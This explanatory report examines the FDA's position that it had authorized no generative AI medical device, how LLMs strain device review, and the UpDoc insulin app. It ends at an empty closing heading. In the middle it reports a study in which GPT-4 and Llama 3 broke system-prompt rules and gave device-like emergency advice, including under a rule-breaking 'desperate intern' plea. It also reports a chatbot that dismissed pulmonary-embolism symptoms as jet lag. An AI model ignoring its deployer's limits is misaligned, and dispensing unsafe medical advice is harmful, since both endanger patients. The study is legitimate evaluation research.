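# The FDA's position that it had authorized no generative AI medical device

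## What did the FDA say, and which products does the statement cover?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose. Since 1995 the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices that contain artificial intelligence (AI). The FDA says none of them is a generative AI device, meaning one that depends on a model that writes text or makes pictures on request. It published this position in October 2023 and has repeated it in several forms since. Most recently, in September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, wrote to the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized a generative AI-enabled device.

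Which products the statement covers depends on what the FDA counts as a device, which permissions it means by "authorized", and how much generative AI a product must contain before the agency calls it generative.

### Devices and the routes to market

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software alone can meet this definition. The FDA therefore starts from a product's intended use, which it infers from the company's statements, the product's design and how the product reaches its users. A training aid for medical students is probably not a device, but an app built on the same language model is one if it analyzes a patient's data and recommends a treatment. Both examples follow the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations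 for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also removed some software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists the exclusions: software that supports a health care facility's administration, encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, serves as electronic patient records, or stores, transfers or displays certain data. A fifth exclusion, for some software that advises clinicians, matters most for generative AI.

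A company whose software is a device has three routes through FDA review. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most devices of low to moderate risk go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If a low- to moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can request De Novo classification. "Authorization" refers to permission through any of the three routes. MedTech Dive found that 96% of the AI devices authorized between 1995 and 2022 had gone through 510(k) clearance.

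Some medical devices are sold without FDA authorization. The FDA generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from review before sale. For certain other low-risk software, it uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to enforce the requirements even though the software meets the legal definition of a device. The FDA suggested in 2024 that some generative products might fall into this category, such as tools that generate health reminders for people with chronic diseases. Such a product could be a medical device and be sold lawfully, and the FDA's statement that it had authorized none would still be true.

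### Three overlapping terms

The FDA describes generative AI as models that "mimic the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce new text, images, audio or video. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model trained on a very large amount of writing to produce new text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT runs on an LLM. Midjourney is also generative AI, but it makes images, so people would not normally call it a language model.

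A "foundation model" is a large, broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a device can use one without generating any text or images. The FDA gave the example of two products built on the same foundation model. One identifies tumor tissue in a biopsy image, and the other is a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. The agency called both products generative, although older AI can also identify tumor tissue. It also noted that some researchers are trying out generative models for tasks that older AI already does, such as sorting images into categories or outlining an organ. So a count of devices with foundation models would not show how many devices are generative, and a count of generative devices would depend on whether one classifies them by their model or by their output.

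### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the FDA added 171 devices to its public list of AI devices, bringing the total to nearly 700, and published notes on trends alongside the update. According to MedTech Dive, the agency said in one note that, as of October 19, it had authorized no device that uses generative AI or artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's) or "is powered by large language models". ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and Medical Device Network wrote that the FDA "was keen to highlight" the point.

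In early 2024 AdvaMed, a device industry trade association, used the absence of generative AI to reassure the public. Its leaflet *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Technology Myths vs. Facts* repeated the FDA's sentence almost word for word. One of the myths listed was that AI devices might put fake results into patients' scans, and AdvaMed answered that AI in medical devices has nothing in common with the chatbots in the news.

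By November 2024, when the advisory committee held its first meeting, the list had grown to nearly 1,000 devices. MedTech Dive reported that none of them used "adaptive or generative AI". An adaptive (or "unlocked") model keeps learning after its release, and the FDA confirmed in its briefing paper that it had not yet authorized a device that used one. A generative model doesn't have to be adaptive, since developers can deploy a large language model (LLM) either locked or unlocked. Even a locked LLM would therefore have been the first generative AI device on the list.

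The 2025 version of the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page no longer included the sentence. The FDA updated the page on July 10, 2025, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. In place of the sentence, the agency said it would "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models, including LLMs, so that doctors and patients could recognize when a device has LLM-based functions. It encouraged companies to mention such functions in their public summaries.

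That plan has some bearing on how reliable the statement is. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and it warns that those summaries leave out most of what a company submits. If a company's summary doesn't mention a language model, the list won't reveal it to anyone outside the agency. FDA reviewers see the full applications, so they are far better placed to know. But the agency would have little need to explore methods of finding LLMs if it already had a complete index of those in authorized devices.

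The later statements vary in scope and confidence. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), written for the advisory committee's second meeting in November 2025, put the total at over 1,200 AI devices and reported that none had authorization for mental health uses. This claim covers only mental health, but it applies to AI of every kind. On June 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service put the total at about 1,450 and wrote that the FDA "does not appear to have authorized" any generative AI device. The hedge is sensible for an outside body working largely from public information, and Davis Jamison's email three months later did not include one.

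### "Uses" and "integral"

The FDA defined the term "GenAI-enabled device" between the first and latest versions of its statement. In its 2024 briefing paper, it used the term for a device in which generative methods or models are "integral to the device's output or functionality". The FDA explained that generative AI has to play a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enable its output.

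The 2024 definition covers a narrower category than the 2023 sentence. Suppose a heart monitor detects irregular rhythms with a conventional algorithm, and its maker adds a language model that rewrites the result in friendlier words for the patient. Under the 2023 wording, the monitor would count as a generative AI device because it uses generative AI. Under the 2024 definition it might not, because detection is its primary function and would work just as well without the language model. But the friendlier text is arguably part of the output, and the definition doesn't settle whether the monitor counts, since "integral" and "critical" are both matters of degree.

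The September 2026 statement, as MedTech Dive reported it, uses the later wording. If Davis Jamison meant the term in its 2024 sense, the government claimed less in 2026 than in 2023, although the two statements sound alike. The difference affects products such as UpDoc, an insulin-dosing app that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and whose maker says it uses LLMs.

### A record of decisions, not a ban

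Every version of the statement describes the FDA's past decisions. The FDA has not banned generative AI in devices, and much of its recent conduct suggests it is open to them. It has given several generative products breakthrough designation, which gives a company faster and closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell. MedTech Dive lists two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiology report, one from the imaging company Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of the radiology practice Radiology Partners, and a Modella AI tool that analyzes pathology images and clinical data. The Congressional Research Service reports that a patient-facing application from RecovryAI received the same designation in March 2026. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking the public how it should regulate generative AI devices.

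The FDA has let some generative products reach patients without authorization. Its pilot program TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) exempts participating companies from the authorization requirement while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

The statement does not show whether companies applied and failed or never applied. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are holding back until the agency clarifies what it will ask for.

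### Generative AI in medicine without FDA review

Doctors and patients already use a lot of generative AI that the statement does not cover, much of it for paperwork. A 2025 systematic review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, gives the example of Nuance DAX Copilot, which is built into the Epic health record system, records the conversation between doctor and patient, and writes the clinical note. The review attributes this use to a regulatory gap, because an LLM application can fall outside device rules if its maker did not design it for a medical purpose or to replace clinical judgment.

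Other tools that are not regulated as devices are closer to the diagnosis. Radiology Partners has used a generative tool that reads the body of a radiologist's report and drafts the "impression", the summary of findings at the end, for the radiologist to check and edit. The practice tested it anyway, and Nina Kottler, its associate chief medical officer for clinical AI, presented the results to the advisory committee in November 2024, MedTech Dive reported. A panel of radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports and found a clinically significant error rate of 4.8% in the AI drafts, against 1% in the versions that radiologists had edited. In one case the report mentioned a femur without specifying which leg, and the model filled in "right" when it was the left. Kottler concluded that the tool should not work on its own. She also doubted that telling radiologists to be careful on every exam was much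 of a safeguard when the tool makes a mistake about one time in twenty.

Wellness features form another large group. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products. The feature analyzes users' data and gives them personalized wellness recommendations, and Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it did not require a submission to the FDA. There are also tens of thousands of mental health apps, and the FDA says that most of those on sale are consumer wellness products that it has neither reviewed nor authorized. It adds that users may not know the difference between these and the few authorized devices.

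General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are currently outside the FDA's purview because their developers offer them for general purposes, but people still ask them medical questions. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the advisory committee in 2025 about a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users reported using one for mental health. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found that two popular LLMs readily gave device-like advice despite instructions to comply with FDA guidelines. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, told MedTech Dive that she regards commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. On that view, the FDA's statement, however accurate, applies to the better-supervised part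 of the market.

### Software that advises clinicians

The remaining exclusion covers clinical decision support (CDS), software that helps a health care professional decide what to do. The Cures Act exempts it from the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a laboratory test on blood, for instance), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
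2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about an individual patient.

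Software that analyzes X-rays fails the first criterion, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. An LLM that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor from the doctor's written notes is much more likely to meet the criteria.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on how it interprets the four criteria, with 32 worked examples. In an interview with Carey for *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School pointed to two uses on which he said the agency had reversed its 2022 position. One is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The other is software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's written findings and includes a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review,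 revise and finalize. Under the 2022 guidance, that recommendation would have made the software a device, even though it uses only the text, not the image. Lotter said the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases".

The second use is close to what Radiology Partners' tool already does, but adds a diagnostic recommendation. Lotter acknowledged that a model might recommend the wrong thing and the professional might miss the error, and he called the matter a trade-off between risk and benefit. He expected little effect on traditional radiology AI because any software that analyzes images directly is still a device.

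Goodman and Morgan (2026), of the University of Maryland School of Medicine, were more worried. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, they argued that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting, which the earlier policy would probably have required. They welcomed the prospect of easier access to care but were concerned about how software presents its conclusions to doctors. The fourth criterion is whether the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Goodman and Morgan think safety also depends on how much information the software presents and in what form, since too little can cause a patient to be overlooked and too much can obscure important details or lead to needless tests. They add that without regulatory pressure, companies may have little incentive to build more cautious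 systems.

This was a forecast, written nine days after the guidance came out, about tools that had yet to arrive. But it affects how to read the FDA's count of authorized generative devices, because when the agency decides that a use no longer makes software a device, generative tools for that use can spread through clinics while the count stays at zero.

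## Why do generative models fit badly into device review?

FDA reviewers first consider what a device's maker intends it to do. They then compare it with devices already on sale, examine its test results, and ask whether the maker controls what goes into it. Generative AI complicates all of these steps. The FDA described most of the problems in its briefing paper for the advisory committee's meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024. It asked questions in the paper but did not set policy, and some respondents thought the existing rules were sufficient.

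### Holding a model to its intended use

Most software can't produce output far outside its intended use. A program that outlines the heart on an ultrasound scan will never generate text about the patient's medication, but a language model might unless its developer finds a way to prevent it.

The FDA gave the example of a tool that summarizes a conversation between doctor and patient. If the model makes up a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the tool has gone from summarizing to diagnosing. The agency also described an app that tells people whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug, over which it generally exercises enforcement discretion. A generative version might suggest a different combination, which amounts to treatment advice, or describe an interaction that doesn't exist. Its maker would still intend the same modest purpose, but reviewers would now need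 evidence that the product sticks to it.

People also disagree about the intended use of products already available to the public. In *AI in Medicine*, a piece for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

*Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model within bounds just by telling it to stay there. The figures here come from the September 2024 preprint, which used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorization because it did not meet the criteria for a device, and that it had to obey two rules. It could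 only give information meant to support a health care professional or make recommendations to one, and it could not replace or direct that professional's judgment, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. The first was for advice on preventive care. The second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, so each model gave 25 replies to each kind of request.

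On preventive care, both models' final answers followed the rules, although Llama 3 began to give device-like advice in four replies before replacing it with an apology. In the emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's replies and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like. The intern's plea, though designed to break the rules, produced device-like replies less often than a plain request for help, at 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3. The published version tested stronger instructions. Weissman explained in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that even one or several examples of acceptable replies did not keep the models within the rules.

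These results show that a prompt was not enough to control two models from spring 2024. Developers have released several generations of models since, and a company building a real product could also retrain the model or filter its answers. The test was also hard, because the first rule allowed recommendations about treatment and the second forbade specific ones, which left little room for a compliant answer. In an overdose, a model that refused to mention naloxone, the antidote, would have followed the rules but put the patient at risk. The FDA has since revised the guidance behind those rules, so some of the same replies might be judged differently today.

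It is also unclear how good the advice was. Weissman and colleagues judged all of it clinically appropriate, but their table of examples lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke until doctors have ruled out bleeding. The table may contain a mistake.

### What to compare it with

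In 510(k) clearance, the route most AI devices take, the FDA first asks whether the new device has the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, it then asks whether the difference raises different questions about safety and effectiveness. The FDA thought a generative device would probably raise such questions even if a conventional device with the same intended use were already on sale.

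The company would then have to request De Novo classification, or premarket approval if the risk was high. A successful De Novo request creates a category that competitors can use for their own 510(k) applications. The first company therefore pays for work that benefits its rivals, so each company has a reason to wait for another to go first.

According to the FDA transcript, committee member Thomas Radman, a program director at the National Institutes of Health, asked about a generative device that is exactly as accurate as a conventional one but brings extra risks, such as invented findings or leaks of personal information. He asked whether the agency should call the two equivalent or require the generative device to be more accurate to make up for the risk. The law's comparison allows either answer.

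The 510(k) route that generative AI misses is not a gold standard. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes a study in *PLOS Digital Health* of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers found that companies had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health, and that gaps in evidence passed from predicate devices to their successors. Losing access to that route hurts companies, but it might leave patients with better evidence.

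### Scoring a chest X-ray report

Some software reads chest X-rays only to determine whether the patient has a collapsed lung. To test it, the maker needs X-rays that experts have already labelled. Suppose the maker has 1,000, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. The software flags 90 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. It correctly leaves 855 of the other 900 unflagged, so its specificity is 95%. Every image has one right answer, and the software can only err by missing a collapsed lung or flagging one that isn't there. A reviewer can compare the two percentages with those of an older product.

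Suppose the software writes the whole radiology report. It might comment on the lungs, heart and ribs, and give a side, a size and a degree of certainty for each finding. A tester can still work out the sensitivity for any one condition. But overall specificity requires a count of everything the model could have reported wrongly and didn't, and with free text there is no such count. The answer key is also a problem, because it consists of reports by particular radiologists, and a colleague could have worded any of them differently without being wrong.

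Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, told the committee about several years of attempts to automate the comparison, as the FDA transcript records:

- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words that two reports share. It misses that "effusion" and "fluid collection" mean the same thing.
- BERTScore compares the meanings of words, but it can treat "with" and "without" as similar, which is a serious flaw when the next word is a disease.
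- CheXbert handles negation. It covers only a limited set of conditions, though, and can't tell the left lung from the right.
- RadGraph-F1 extracts each finding together with its location. Of the four it agreed best with radiologists' own scores, but Rajpurkar's group built it for chest X-rays and found it hard to extend to other scans.

A good overall score can hide serious errors, such as a missed emergency in an otherwise accurate report. Rajpurkar's group had experts correct reports line by line and grade each error by severity. Judged by their average error, 68% of AI reports and 69% of human reports were no worse than "clinically significant but non-emergent". But the AI and human reports differed significantly when the group compared the worst error in each report.

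Aldo Badano, who heads the FDA's division for imaging and software reliability, described three alternatives for evaluating generative models. Standard test sets are practical, but developers can tune a model to do well on them. Expert reviewers catch mistakes that word-matching misses, such as "right" for "left", but they are expensive and disagree with one another. A second AI model can grade large numbers of outputs, but it may miss the same errors as the first. The FDA's laboratories were working on a grader of this kind, which checks the generated report against a series of yes-or-no questions. The answers are, in effect, something like the output of the simple classifier, but they cover only the errors somebody thought to ask about.

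Rajpurkar suggested showing an independent panel two reports, one written with AI and one without, and asking which it prefers and whether the difference would change the patient's care. The FDA could then require that the AI version be no more than a set margin worse than the usual standard. In an early comparison of AI and human reports, the experts rated the two as equivalent more than half the time. They tended to prefer the human reports overall, and more strongly when the X-ray was abnormal. The result of such a test would therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases, and the software would look better if most of the X-rays were normal.

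Chatbots need another kind of test. Rajpurkar said that language models do well on medical exam questions, which summarize the case and list possible answers. When his group had models question a simulated patient, they did much worse, largely because they failed to collect the relevant history.

### Unstable and invented answers

So far the example has assumed that the software writes the same report every time. Bernardo Bizzo of the American College of Radiology told the committee that running the same data through a generative model a hundred times may produce different answers. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* reports that researchers have found the same with written questions. A single test run therefore measures only one of the possible outputs, and the maker has to repeat the test to learn how much they vary.

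Developers can easily reduce some of this variation by lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Parminder Bhatia, chief AI officer at the equipment maker GE HealthCare, recommended this to the committee as a way to get repeatable output. But the model may still give a different answer when a doctor rephrases the question. The FDA noted that even slight changes in phrasing can have this effect, and that no maker can reasonably test every input a free-text device might receive. Lowering the temperature also doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

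The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. A language model that its developer has frozen doesn't change with use, but it still falls outside the definition if it picks its words partly by chance, because the same input can then produce different outputs.

Invented content, or "hallucination", complicates a different part of the review, in which a maker has to list the ways its device can fail, estimate the harm from each and show how it has reduced the risk. This is manageable for the collapsed-lung detector. But a report-writing model can invent a fracture, a previous scan or a measurement, and the invention will read as fluently as the rest of the report. Rita Kukafka, a committee member from Columbia University, noted that such errors can be much less visible than ordinary adverse events,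 and wondered whether the FDA should require companies to define how they detect them.

A confidence score would help doctors decide which statements to check. Faisal Mahmood of Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, whose group built a chatbot for pathology, said it was hard to get such a score directly from a generative model. He expected developers to pair the chatbot with a conventional model that makes the diagnosis and can give a confidence score. That could work well for a fixed list of diagnoses, although the descriptive text would still have no score.

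### Building on another company's model

Few device makers train their own large models. Most adapt a foundation model from another company, which usually didn't design it for medicine and may not disclose how it works. The FDA compared this to existing practice with off-the-shelf software, where the device maker "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for safety. The agency said it might need to know a foundation model's architecture, training methods and data, but acknowledged that device makers could struggle to find out.

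Radman told the committee that the companies with the largest language models don't disclose their training data. He said smaller device makers may want to use those models because they can't afford to build their own. A strict disclosure rule could therefore shut them out.

GE HealthCare's Bhatia thought reviewers could do without much of this information. The company had built SonoSAM, an ultrasound tool, on a Meta model for outlining objects in images, without knowing whether Meta had trained the model on any ultrasound scans. It tested the model unchanged, trained it further on about 200,000 ultrasound outlines, and checked the result against correct answers on an independent set of scans. Bhatia argued that knowing more about the original training would not have changed this process much.

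That argument is persuasive for outlining an organ, since a tester can see whether the line is in the right place. It is less persuasive for a chatbot, because its makers can test only a tiny share of the conversations it might have. They would also need new test cases, because an undisclosed training set might already contain the published ones.

Even good testing before authorization does not help if the model later changes. When a device uses a model on another company's servers, that company can update the model and change the device's behavior without the device maker doing anything. The FDA asked the committee how to monitor devices that rely on consumer AI services in this way. A device maker can avoid unexpected updates by keeping its own fixed copy of a model, if the model's developer allows it. Bhatia also suggested introducing new versions of a foundation model through a predetermined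 change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes that the FDA authorizes together with the device. Such a plan covers updates that the device maker chooses to make, but does little about updates the maker doesn't know about.

An extreme case shows what can happen when nobody does this work. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines a blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads and a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". When told of chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Those symptoms can mean a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. The app was not authorized as a medical device, although Freyer and colleagues think its claims made it one.

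### Califf's doubts about hospitals

If tests before sale can't show whether a device is safe, someone has to monitor it afterwards. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, had made this argument with colleagues in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), which *JAMA* published online in October 2024. The article called for special mechanisms to evaluate large language models and their uses, and said that repeated monitoring wherever AI is used should be central to how companies develop it.

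A month later Califf told the committee that hospitals were not ready for this. He had "looked far and wide", according to the FDA transcript, and did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use. He compared relying on premarket results to designing a driving app without learning from drivers. He also said that clinicians across the country were telling him that the reasons for adopting AI were almost purely financial. Hospitals can measure financial returns much more easily than patients' outcomes.

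Califf's remark about health systems was his own impression, not a survey finding, and it applied to all clinical AI. If he was right, generative AI makes the problem worse because it leaves more of the checking until after the sale.

Bizzo described an American College of Radiology monitoring program meant to fill the gap. The college was piloting it at 15 sites for conventional AI that detects bleeding in the skull or blood clots in the lungs. The program compared the AI's result with the radiologist's final report and let each site compare its performance with that of others. The college planned to extend the program to AI-drafted reports by counting the changes radiologists make and judging how many matter clinically. The program supports Califf's point as much as it answers it, since the sites rely on a national body for the comparison.

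Counting corrections also works only if radiologists catch the mistakes. If a radiologist signs off a wrong draft, the monitoring program will record perfect agreement. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist who leads digital products at the St. Louis hospital group BJC HealthCare, admitted to "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too much. He thought it unrealistic to expect busy clinicians to study confidence scores and explanations for every patient, and asked whether hospitals needed separate auditors.

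The FDA has since asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in real use and accepted answers until December 1, 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*.

### The case for the existing routes

Several industry speakers told the committee that the FDA already had the tools it needed. Noah Zimmerman of the medical data company Tempus AI called generative AI "just a technology that medical devices will use to achieve specific purposes". His example was a model that reads a patient's records and extracts the stage of a cancer. The answer is short and checkable, so the maker can test the model like any other. Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic, the committee's industry representative, said the current framework of weighing risks against benefits could work. She worried that doctors would use the technology anyway if the FDA was too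 slow to let it into devices. Zimmerman cited a survey in which one in five physicians already used ChatGPT for clinical tasks.

Bhatia described how a company might start with one specific use, limit what users can ask and what the model can produce, and get that version authorized. It could then expand under a change control plan, for instance from outlining the heart to outlining the kidney. Detecting and classifying lesions would probably be a new intended use, because it involves a judgment about disease.

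All three speakers work for companies that stand to gain from a familiar process, but independent researchers agree with part of the argument. Freyer and colleagues think benchmarks are easier to develop for a narrow task than a broad one. The FDA also expected that careful prompting, checks on inputs and outputs, and foundation models limited to one topic could let makers keep using current tests in some cases.

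A narrow purpose reduces most of these problems. It gives reviewers a definite use to assess and testers a definite answer to score, and it makes finding a predicate more likely. It doesn't solve the problem of a foundation model that changes without notice. The purpose also has to be narrow in practice, and the Weissman experiment is a reason not to accept a developer's instructions as proof that it is. Companies would also have to stop letting people ask the model anything, which is much of a language model's appeal. UpDoc, which only adjusts insulin doses, is the sort of product the industry speakers had in mind.

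## Has the FDA in fact authorized a device that uses an LLM?

The FDA probably has, if UpDoc describes its product correctly. UpDoc (2026) announced in a June 25 press release that the FDA had cleared the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". The clearance appears to date from December 23, 2025. But in September 2026 the government still said that the FDA had authorized no generative AI-enabled device. Both claims can be true only if a device can use an LLM without being "generative AI-enabled", and the FDA's 2024 definition leaves some room for that.

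UpDoc did not give a clearance number in its release. That day, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through device review, suggested in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the release might refer to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. The law firms McGuireWoods (*A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*) and Steptoe (*The Weekly Inference*) have since linked the release to the December clearance, K253281. They are probably right, since K253281 covers an app called UpDoc that talks to patients with diabetes.

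### What the FDA cleared

Two public documents describe the device in detail: the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), with a summary by UpDoc attached, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which gives the reviewers' account.

The app is for adults with type 2 diabetes and requires a prescription. Patients who take insulin often need several small dose changes before their blood glucose settles. UpDoc's chief executive, the primary care physician Sharif Vakili, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that a patient may have to wait three months between appointments for each change. With UpDoc, the doctor uses a web portal to choose in advance the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms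 and doses taken by typing them into the app, chatting with it or speaking to it. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.

UpDoc's cloud software has two parts, a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service". According to the documents, the software computes insulin instructions from the limits the doctor has set. The documents don't describe how the two parts divide the work, but the names suggest that the Clinical Service does the computing.

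Unless the doctor specifies otherwise, the app can't change the dose by more than 20% in one adjustment. It can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases prompt a review by the doctor.

According to UpDoc's summary, the app records only whether symptoms are present and does not interpret or diagnose them. If the doctor's protocol lists the symptom, the app may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the protocol doesn't list it, the app always locks and gives that advice, so a patient who reports an unlisted rash, for example, should not get a new dose.

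### The comparison with d-Nav

UpDoc went through 510(k) clearance, which requires a predicate. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from Hygieia that has the same intended use but takes its data from a keypad or a glucose meter. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose". The agency regulates such calculators under a rule written for devices that predict lung function. Innolitics describes the rule as sparse and not specific to AI.

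The two documents differ on what is new about UpDoc. The company's summary lists voice and chat among the "key differences" from d-Nav. The reviewers' comparison table lists only one difference, the selection of insulins, and the text below it adds the change control plan. Their comparison does not mention that patients can hold a conversation with UpDoc but not with d-Nav.

The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025, and decided it 85 days later. The median for AI devices cleared in 2025 was 142 days, according to *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The quick review is consistent with reviewers having seen the device as a familiar kind of product, but it could also mean that the application was complete.

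For its FDA application, UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The FDA concluded that patients and clinicians could operate the app without dangerous errors. Its summary does not give the number of participants or how often the agent wrote down something other than what the patient had said.

The company's press release mentions a "landmark clinical trial" at Stanford. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that this trial used an earlier research system and that "it wasn't UpDoc at that time". Over two months, 81% of patients using the research system got their glucose under control, compared with about 25% of those on standard care. This is good evidence for adjusting insulin more often, but it is weak evidence about an LLM because the trial ended on December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT came out.

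### What the model does

Neither FDA document mentions an LLM or generative AI. A voice and chat interface doesn't prove that the product uses an LLM, since the Stanford system also talked to patients and its trial began in 2021. The claim that the product uses LLMs comes from the company.

The claim that UpDoc uses LLMs has at least been consistent. Innolitics traces it to January 2024, when Healthcare IT News reported that UpDoc's technology used several LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. One of UpDoc's patents describes prompting an LLM and giving it blank fields to fill in from the conversation. In the patent's examples, a separate algorithm calculates the dose, and the conversational agent then speaks the result. The patent doesn't show how the cleared version works, but the design it describes matches the division between the two services.

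UpDoc's public summary is dated December 19, 2025, five months after the FDA encouraged companies to mention LLM-based functions in these summaries. It mentions none, so anyone searching the summaries for language models would miss the device. FDA reviewers may well have learned about the model from the full application, though.

Outside commentators mostly agree on what the LLM does. Steptoe wrote that the device got through the FDA "by keeping the model away from the decisions", and Digital Health Insights wrote that the model isn't deciding whether to change a dose. Vakili similarly said that the agent adjusts the dose but that he has "neatly bounded what it's allowed to do".

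This design keeps the chatbot from making up a dose, but the model could still pass the wrong facts to the calculator, which Innolitics considers the main risk. Suppose a patient on 20 units of insulin says their glucose is 115 and the agent records 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, the dose should stay the same, but a calculator working correctly from the recorded number may raise it. The default limit would keep the increase to 4 units, and averaging several readings would reduce the error. The app may also read the number back for the patient to confirm, as Innolitics assumes in its sketch of the system.

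The lock on unlisted symptoms has the same weakness, because it protects a patient only if the agent detects that they have mentioned a symptom. Patients don't always describe symptoms clearly, and one might say they "had a funny turn" on the stairs. An LLM should be better at recognizing this than older voice software, which is a reasonable argument for using one, but it also means that a safety feature may depend on the LLM.

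### Changes after clearance

The FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. Under the plan, UpDoc can change default settings, add insulins and dosing features, redesign the screens and add new ways of entering data, all without a new application. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The software must also pass all of its automated tests.

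These conditions suit a calculator better than an LLM, because an LLM can phrase the same answer in many ways and no list of tests covers everything a patient might say. The published list of changes does not mention replacing the language model, although Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that better frontier models help systems like UpDoc run more effectively and give patients a smoother experience. If a change falls outside the plan, UpDoc has to assess whether it needs a new submission. The plan allows the company to add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. That would be a modest change for an app with fixed text, but an LLM would also have to understand what patients say in the new language.

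### Is the LLM "integral"?

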